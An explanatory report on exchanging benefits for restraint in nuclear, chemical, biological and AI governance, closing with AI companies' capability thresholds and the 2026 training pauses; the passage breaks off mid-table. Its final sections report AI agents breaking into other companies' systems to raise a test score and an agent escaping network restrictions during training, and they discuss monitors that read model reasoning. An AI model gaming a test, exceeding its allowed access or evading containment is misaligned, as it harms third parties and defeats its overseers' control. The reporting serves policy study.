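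Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added provisions that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator and that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own bomb project and admit foreign surveyors while the United States was still armed. Soviet diplomats refused to give up the veto and proposed that the United States destroy its bombs before governments worked out the controls. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin may have wanted a bomb on any terms, so a better sequence might not have saved the plan.

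### Help with conditions attached

By December 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and American secrecy had failed to stop their spread. In a speech that month, later known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. Little came of the shared stockpile. Most help went directly from one country to another, under agreements in which the recipient promised not to use it for weapons.

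The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under its founding statute, it aims to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose.

This is a dual mandate, with some of the weaknesses that ruined the Atomic Energy Commission. But the case for dividing the IAEA is weaker, because nobody can force a sovereign state to accept inspectors the way Congress could force American companies to accept a separate regulator. Many poorer members care much more about the agency's help with cancer treatment or crops than about its inspections. If separate agencies handled the two functions, these countries might join only the one that helps them.

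The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments opened for signature in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, made the exchange general. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Three of its articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids members to supply such material to those countries without safeguards.
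- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Safeguards are a specific duty that inspectors can check, but Article VI has no deadline, and members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five nuclear-weapon states have not met their obligations under it. Article IV does not exclude the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, although either kind can make bomb material. A member can build such plants lawfully and then leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

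Even so, Fuhrmann's dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008) notes that no country had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty. This is limited evidence that the treaty restrains its members, because countries that were set on having a bomb, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. Historians also doubt that the bargain explains the treaty's success. A review by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, describes research according to which the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If pressure from the two superpowers held the treaty together, a similar offer without that pressure might persuade countries to sign but do little to restrain them.

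### Fuel as leverage

A supplier has the most influence when the customer has to keep buying from it. Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, which run on enriched uranium and need new fuel regularly. Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes and only 12 that make fuel rods for these reactors. Eleven of the 12 belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask for safeguards on what they export. In 1978 the United States began requiring safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

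Taiwan and South Korea felt this pressure in the 1970s, when they had secret weapons programmes and were building nuclear power stations. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials present thought they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada joined the United States in pressing South Korea and threatened to withhold reactors unless Seoul gave up a plant for extracting plutonium. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on American military protection, which Washington threatened to withdraw, so it is unclear how much the fuel mattered by itself.

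Swedish officials had planned a civilian nuclear programme partly to get plutonium for weapons. By 1963 they had worked out that reactors using enriched uranium from the United States made more financial sense. The United States had kept the price low to encourage this choice, and the fuel came with inspections. Sweden's civilian programme ended up making a bomb more costly to build.

A supplier loses this leverage when it puts other priorities first. India and Pakistan both faced American sanctions over their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it wanted cooperation on other matters. Competition between suppliers also weakens the leverage. The United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, to promise not to make nuclear fuel, terms that became known as the "Gold Standard". According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education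 Center's *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making*, the State Department seemed to want to disown its success with Taiwan almost as soon as the news got out. Diplomats have reason to be wary of such a standard, because a customer who dislikes American terms can buy from someone else, and the United States then loses both the sale and its influence.

A supplier also cannot punish cheating it does not see. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and assumed that Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get a bomb. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Inspectors had been checking the material Iraq declared, while the important work went on elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement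 under which a country gives inspectors more information and wider access.

### The dispute over civilian help

This leverage is worth little if civilian help leads countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built. Political scientists have looked for this effect in records of which countries received help and which later started weapons programmes, but their findings conflict.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argued that the knowledge and equipment make a bomb more tempting and more feasible.

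In the earlier dissertation, each additional agreement raised the rate at which countries started weapons programmes by 11% and the rate at which they acquired weapons by 12%. Argentina, for example, had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it began its military programme. Fuhrmann calculates that the eight extra agreements raised its rate of starting a programme by 88%, which is eight times 11%, but in a model of this type the increases compound to about 130%. Having a long-standing military rival had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 868%. The evidence for the 11% figure was also fairly weak, as it was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Many of the largest recipients never built a bomb, including Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium, which had more than 90 agreements each.

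In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow looked at help from the IAEA itself between 1972 and 2000. They singled out projects related to the fuel cycle, such as finding uranium or designing reactors. An otherwise average country with 0.7 of these projects in a year had a 0.14% chance of running a weapons programme, compared with 0.75% for one with 4.1 projects. Once they included this help in their model, agreements between countries no longer had a significant effect, which counts against Fuhrmann's result, at least for those years.

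A former inspector said that Pakistan's weapons programme used uranium from sources found with the help of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 2005, the IAEA's safeguards staff reviewed assistance projects only after the agency had approved them. When one official marked several projects as risky, the reviewers were stunned because nobody had done so before.

Miller asked more narrowly whether nuclear power stations lead to weapons. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. After Miller allowed for this, their odds of starting a programme were 1.4 times as high as those of other countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied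 the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine models, nuclear power was associated with slightly lower odds. Among countries that pursued a bomb, four of the nine with power programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

Miller's explanation is that power stations attract attention. In 60 declassified assessments, American intelligence underestimated 15% of weapons programmes in countries with power reactors and 52% in countries without them. It exaggerated programmes much more often in countries with power reactors. Countries pursuing weapons were under American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a power programme and in 9% if they did not.

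Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, about four of them in countries with reactors. With so few, one doubtful case can change the result, and Iran is such a case because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power. They are good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence that there is no effect.

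A harder problem is that a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for help with uranium, so the plan may cause the help. Brown and Kaplow checked for this by comparing new weapons programmes with help received three years earlier. The link was weaker but still there, and a government can keep its intentions secret for longer than three years. Suppliers also choose whom to help. They can refuse a direct agreement with a country they distrust, which may then turn to the IAEA, where politics matters less. That might explain why IAEA projects predicted weapons programmes better than direct agreements did.

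The three studies are easier to reconcile if they are compared by the lasting effects of each kind of help. Training and uranium prospecting leave a country with skills and materials that nobody can take away, while a power station that runs on imported fuel leaves it dependent on further deliveries. Suppliers drew a similar distinction after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Within a few years, the main exporters and the IAEA had restricted help with enrichment and plutonium extraction. Miller attributes the fact that power programmes have done so little harm to restraints like these, so the study does not support exporting reactors without them.

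### Banning purposes instead of substances

The problem was harder in chemistry because many dangerous materials are widely used in industry. Factories make plastics with phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War. Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in a few steps. No government would ban such substances, and an international authority could hardly own the chemical industry.

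The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended use. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and held in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine to treat water, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. This has become more useful since a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 candidates within hours (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*). Many were new, and the software predicted that they would be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

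Intentions are hard to inspect, so the treaty also sorts known chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses:

| | Typical contents | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol | Declarations, inspections and no trade with non-members |
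| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Declarations and inspections above higher thresholds, and assurances about use from buyers in non-member countries |

Inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals to decide where to look, which spares most companies from close supervision. The ban is not limited to the chemicals listed, so a government cannot escape it by altering a molecule slightly. In return for accepting the ban, members may trade chemicals and share chemical knowledge for peaceful purposes under Article XI, and they should not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with the treaty.

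Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, visit declared factories. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. By 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. This did not cover undeclared weapons, and Syria, which joined in 2013, later used both sarin and chlorine against its own people. The treaty made these attacks illegal and helped investigators attribute some of them, but it did not prevent them.

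### Why chemical companies wanted to be inspected

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade association for American chemical companies, lobbied the Senate to ratify a treaty even though it would send foreign inspectors into its members' factories.

One reason was the rule on trade with non-members. The treaty was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the Senate rejected it, American companies would lose the right to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to members three years after that date and would face extra paperwork on Schedule 3 chemicals. The association estimated that the industry could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. That was only about 1% of its exports, but German and Japanese competitors would have welcomed the business.

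The companies had also helped make the inspections tolerable. Their representatives advised negotiators for years and took part in practice inspections, and the final text allows a company to protect trade secrets during a visit. Most firms would only have to fill in forms. The industry also did not want the public to associate it with poison gas, which it no longer made for the government.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline. Opponents argued that it was impossible to verify, that the most dangerous governments would stay out or cheat, and that Article XI would help hostile countries acquire useful chemistry. These were serious objections, and Syria later did cheat. But the treaty required the United States to give up little, because it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons and could rely on nuclear and conventional ones instead.

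The companies were what Yandle calls bootleggers, since they had a financial interest in a rule that others supported on moral grounds. The alliance worked because the penalty for staying out fell on firms with influence in the Senate.

### What a country could get for limiting AI

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed similar exchanges for AI. Some works draw lessons from older treaties, including *Governing dual-use technologies*, a 2024 review of past security agreements. The proposals differ mainly in what a country would receive.

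*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) makes the vaguest offer. This draft treaty would limit the computing power used for advanced AI, and its Article VII commits members to collaborate "in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. It does not specify the benefits, the amounts or who would provide them, so a government considering leaving could not tell what it would lose.

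*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international project for safety research with plentiful computing power and access to advanced models. The project would make its safety findings public. To give countries a reason to join, members would jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or get cheap licences to use them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that are not at the forefront of development. It also describes a penalty for staying out. An international body would certify countries that meet its safety standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This resembles the rule that helped to win over American chemical companies, and it could work similarly if enough countries with large markets joined. If only a few did,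 their companies would lose customers and press their governments to leave.

Safety research is the easiest thing to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that some safety advances give their owners very little competitive advantage, and notes that Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Rivals can exchange such work even when they agree on nothing else. But research that everyone is better off sharing is a poor bargaining chip, because the supplier would harm itself by withholding it.

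Some safety research also reveals how to build more capable systems. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint project could spread dual-use technology, and that leading companies might do less safety research of their own. It recommends restricted membership, strict information security and part-time posts for the companies' researchers. Restricted membership would keep out some of the countries that the benefits were meant to attract.

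### Copies that nobody can recall

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it or pass it on. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that software and data are easy to copy, share and steal. A supplier who hands over the weights therefore cannot withdraw access if the recipient later breaks its promises.

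The supplier keeps some leverage if AI continues to improve quickly, because an old copy loses much of its commercial value and a country that wants the next version has to stay on good terms with the supplier. New models resemble reactor fuel in this respect. But an old model that can help someone design a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out, so refusing an upgrade can hurt the country's economy without reducing the danger from the model already supplied.

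The form of the benefit therefore matters a great deal:

| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Could the recipient use it to cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Yes, but the supplier can filter and monitor requests |
| A copy of the weights | No | Yes, and the recipient can remove the safeguards |
| Time in the supplier's data centre | Yes, immediately | Yes, by training a dangerous model, but the supplier can watch for this |
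| Computer chips | Only future deliveries and repairs | Yes, with little outside supervision |
| A share of AI companies' revenue | Yes, future payments | Only by buying something dangerous with the money |

Access to AI over the internet is the closest equivalent to imported reactor fuel, and Emery-Xu and colleagues see a case for providing advanced AI this way, without handing over the model itself. But a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign model has to trust the supplier not to cut off access over an unrelated dispute or read what its officials type. The more leverage the arrangement gives the supplier, the less attractive it is to a government that values its independence. Sharing revenue instead avoids much of this difficulty, though a rich country's parliament may not keep approving the payments year after year.

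Any of these offers also has to be better than what a country can get without signing. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so the incentive to sign is only how much better the offered models are than the best free ones. A single developer outside the agreement can therefore make the exchange less valuable.

### Finding a hidden project

Cheating on an AI agreement could be harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear one, because model weights fit on ordinary storage devices and give off no radiation. Tracking computing power offers the best hope of detection, since training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the AI supply chain has several chokepoints, where a few companies or countries control something that everyone else needs. Governments could use these chokepoints to track who has enough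 chips for a forbidden project, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. This method becomes less effective if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if the dangerous step is a small change to an existing model.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Chemical companies accepted inspections that protected their trade secrets, but military AI may be harder to show to outsiders. Inspectors can count a country's missiles without making them less useful, but revealing a cyber weapon can destroy its value because it depends on a flaw unknown to the target. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the IAEA has mostly inspected regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to inspections as invasive.

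AI differs from nuclear weapons in who has to be restrained. The NPT asked countries without bombs to stay without them, and those with bombs had civilian technology to offer in return. In AI, the countries that could build the most dangerous systems first already have the benefits, so cheap access to American models gives the United States no reason to slow down. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion that leading countries might join an agreement to increase their global market share, but companies can often sell abroad without a treaty. The main thing each leading country could offer the others is its own restraint, which would require verification between rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers limiting a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute.

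Some proposals, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium, would give one international organisation a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They revive the main idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal report on atomic energy. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than rival national projects, because any large project outside it would be suspect. But the leading country would have to hand over its best models before it knew that its rivals had stopped, and the rivals would have to stop before they were sure of a share. American and Soviet diplomats could not agree on the order of similar steps for atomic energy in 1946.

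## Letting work proceed in steps matched to its risk

Regulators of laboratory research usually deal with single experiments, whereas the great powers in 1946 were bargaining over a whole technology. The regulators sort experiments by potential harm and require stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. They halt only the experiments for which nobody has an adequate precaution, and revise the sorting as evidence arrives.

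Benefit-focused researchers can accept this approach because most work continues, and risk-focused researchers can accept it because the most dangerous experiments are put on hold. The two camps have to agree roughly on how dangerous a given experiment is, and on who may end a halt, but they don't have to agree on whether the technology as a whole is a good idea.

### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Their method for making this "recombinant DNA" was simple enough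 for many laboratories to use.

In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They urged only caution about adding ordinary animal DNA to bacteria, and they asked for no limits on other genetics research. They admitted that they were judging possible dangers with little data.

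The letter had no legal force, yet researchers seem to have followed it. It asked for little, and its signers were giving up their own experiments. It also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next, so nobody had to fear an indefinite halt.

### Asilomar

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, and many wanted to get back to work. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, worried that guidelines would harden into law. Lawyers then explained that a laboratory could face ruinous damages claims if its bacteria made someone ill, which made agreed rules look more attractive.

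The most useful idea at the meeting was biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner promoted. Physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, keeps bacteria inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria too weak to live anywhere else. Using both multiplies the protection. If a careless researcher pours a million bacteria down the drain, and only one in 100 million can survive there, a hundred such accidents would produce one survivor on average.

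The participants agreed, with only a handful of votes against, to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated risk. A few experiments would still have to wait, including those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for potent toxins.

### One experiment under the rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment had four levels, ranging from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practices, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment had three. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, EK2 was a weakened strain of which no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals and people.

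Several teams wanted to copy a rat's insulin gene in bacteria, hoping eventually to make human insulin for people with diabetes. The guidelines set containment levels based on where the DNA came from, on the assumption that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more likely to carry something that could infect people. Rats are mammals but not primates, so the experiment needed P3 and EK2 containment. The same experiment with human tissue needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

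The rules slowed one route to human insulin but left a safer one open. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its human insulin experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. After weeks of awkward work, the group found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples and that it had copied the rat gene again. Genentech, which Boyer had helped found, instead built the human gene from chemicals. A synthetic gene could not carry a stray virus, so lighter precautions were enough. Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin by August 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

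The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding, though companies generally followed them too. The NIH could withdraw grants, and that was enough for researchers to take the guidelines seriously without criminal penalties. One group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the rat insulin gene before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier.

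Evidence soon made the original precautions look excessive. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that scientists were unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic germ by accident. Researchers also put the genes of a mouse virus into *E. coli* under P4 conditions and fed the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the end of 1978. By 1980 a team could do the rat insulin experiment at P1 with the ordinary strain.

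Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism in this research. That record does not prove that the guidelines prevented a disaster, and the later experiments suggest that most of the feared hazards did not exist. Watson came to regard the episode as a waste of time, and it did delay some laboratories by a few years. But Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s and passed none, and researchers would have found it harder to argue against a law if they had had no rules of their own.

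### Who was not at the meeting

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had chosen the participants, most of whom wanted to do the experiments. They had also limited the agenda to accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because there was so much else to settle in a few days.

The agreement covered only accidents, and leaving out weapons was a serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and was then building up a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make pathogens more dangerous. No containment level could have stopped a government that wanted its organisms to cause disease. Still, if the meeting had also tried to settle weapons and human genetics, it would probably have reached no agreement at all.

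Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that outsiders could take part in decisions about research without undermining the system of matching precautions to risk. In 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, challenged Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, and the city halted the riskier research for several months. A board of residents, most of them without scientific training, heard evidence from both sides. It recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions, which the city wrote into local law. The NIH later enlarged its own advisory committee to include more people from outside the field.

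### Bird flu and the advice on publication

In 2011, two NIH-funded research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics thought the researchers had created the pandemic threat they were warning about.

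The dispute began over publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to allow for discussion. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It did so partly because officials had found no workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared within a few months.

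The researchers ended their halt themselves after about a year, in January 2013, for countries that had settled their rules. The molecular biologists had ended theirs in much the same way, but this time many scientists thought the underlying question was still open.

### Two groups of scientists

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had several accidents. Dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at the NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

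In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists and other experts, asked for limits on experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential for understanding disease and that existing laboratories could do it safely.

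The two groups' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist in the Cambridge Working Group, and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. At the lower figure, a laboratory would cause one every 10,000 years on average. Fouchier replied with an estimate of one every tens of billions of years. Regulators who disagreed this much could not put the same experiment in the same risk class.

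In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous by certain routes, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects, then exempted ten of them. A risk assessment of about a thousand pages compared altered viruses with natural ones, but records of laboratory accidents were too poor for a firm estimate of the absolute risk.

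### Three policies in eight years

The government lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review. Before the health department funded work likely to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects. The NIH, which wanted to fund the proposals, decided which ones to send to the panel, and the panel's members and discussions were secret. Critics could not tell whether few projects were dangerous or the NIH had sent too few.

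Covid-19 then turned a technical argument into a national one. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory, and Republicans in Congress investigated American grants for coronavirus research in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy with two categories of research. It set stricter rules for the most dangerous work and left review of the other category mainly to institutions and funding agencies. Universities had a year to prepare.

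On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. It suspended such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. An institution that violated the order could lose its federal research grants for up to five years.

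The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement. It missed the deadline in September 2025, and researchers were still waiting at the end of that year. In 2013 the flu researchers could end the halt themselves, but this time the decision belonged to the White House, which had to write the new rule before the halt could end.

### Why the steps did not work

The scheme was a bad fit for the influenza experiments. In recombinant DNA research, the feared danger was a side effect, so a team that wanted to make insulin lost very little by using weakened bacteria. But a team studying what makes a virus spread needs a virus that can spread. Some researchers designed a flu virus that would grow in ferrets but not in human cells, and others proposed safer methods that study only parts of a virus. Fouchier's supporters doubted that these alternatives could answer every important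 question.

Evidence also comes in too slowly. A mouse experiment could show within weeks whether recombinant bacteria were infectious, but no such test can measure the chance of a rare laboratory accident causing a pandemic. If ten laboratories each had the higher risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, there would still be about a 90% chance that none of them caused a pandemic in ten years. Ten years without one would therefore give neither group much reason to change its mind.

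Physical precautions also don't stop people from learning how to make a virus by reading a paper. The sealed laboratories that Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit imagined had this weakness. Asilomar had left out weapons, which became the main subject in 2011.

The promise that most work will continue is also less reassuring to researchers whose own work is forbidden. In 2014 a few laboratories lost the experiments they had built their programmes around, though most virologists lost nothing. The benefit to the public, who would suffer in a pandemic, was less visible than insulin. Supporters hoped the results would improve flu surveillance and vaccines, but critics replied that surveillance was too patchy for the results to be of much use.

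### Capability thresholds

AI companies openly copied the laboratories' design. Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on American biosafety standards, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. In 2025, a level 2 model might answer questions about biological weapons, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and block dangerous answers. If these protections were not ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

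The policy had an early test in February 2025, when members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, even though competitors were preparing their own and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and the company released it. Amodei called the decision painful, but a delay of a few days is only a mild test of a policy.

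Other companies have similar schemes. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the common design, in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to precautions at each one, and is prepared to pause if those precautions are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that the companies' policies share.

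OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of a "High" model before releasing it. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The leaders who run the business also decide whether a model may proceed. They can accept or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board oversees them.

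Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended such policies against the complaint that they are vague. Karnofsky argued that AI risk research could take decades to mature, so companies should try rough commitments now and improve them, as they do with their products. On this view, critics should worry less about gaps in the first version than about how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions.

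The NIH guidelines improved in much this way, but the NIH loosened them because experiments had shown that the hazard was smaller than expected. A company may loosen its policy for other reasons. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This makes commercial sense because one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

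Classification is harder for AI models than it was for recombinant DNA. The NIH could classify an experiment by its ingredients before it began. A developer has to at least partly train a model to find out what it can do, so a dangerous model may spend weeks under precautions meant for a weaker one. Companies also sort hazards by subject, but Mengesha gives examples that span subjects, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

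### The halts of 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows what happens when the classification comes late. In July its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents did so on their own initiative, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

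On 7 August OpenAI found that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had put in that class. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

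OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and to extend its monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

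The new monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect its actual goals, as Fortune (2026) noted.

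On 20 September, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company admitting that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed this could not happen. OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

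In August, Anthropic saw no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.

| | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
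|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Other research and training, and all products | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
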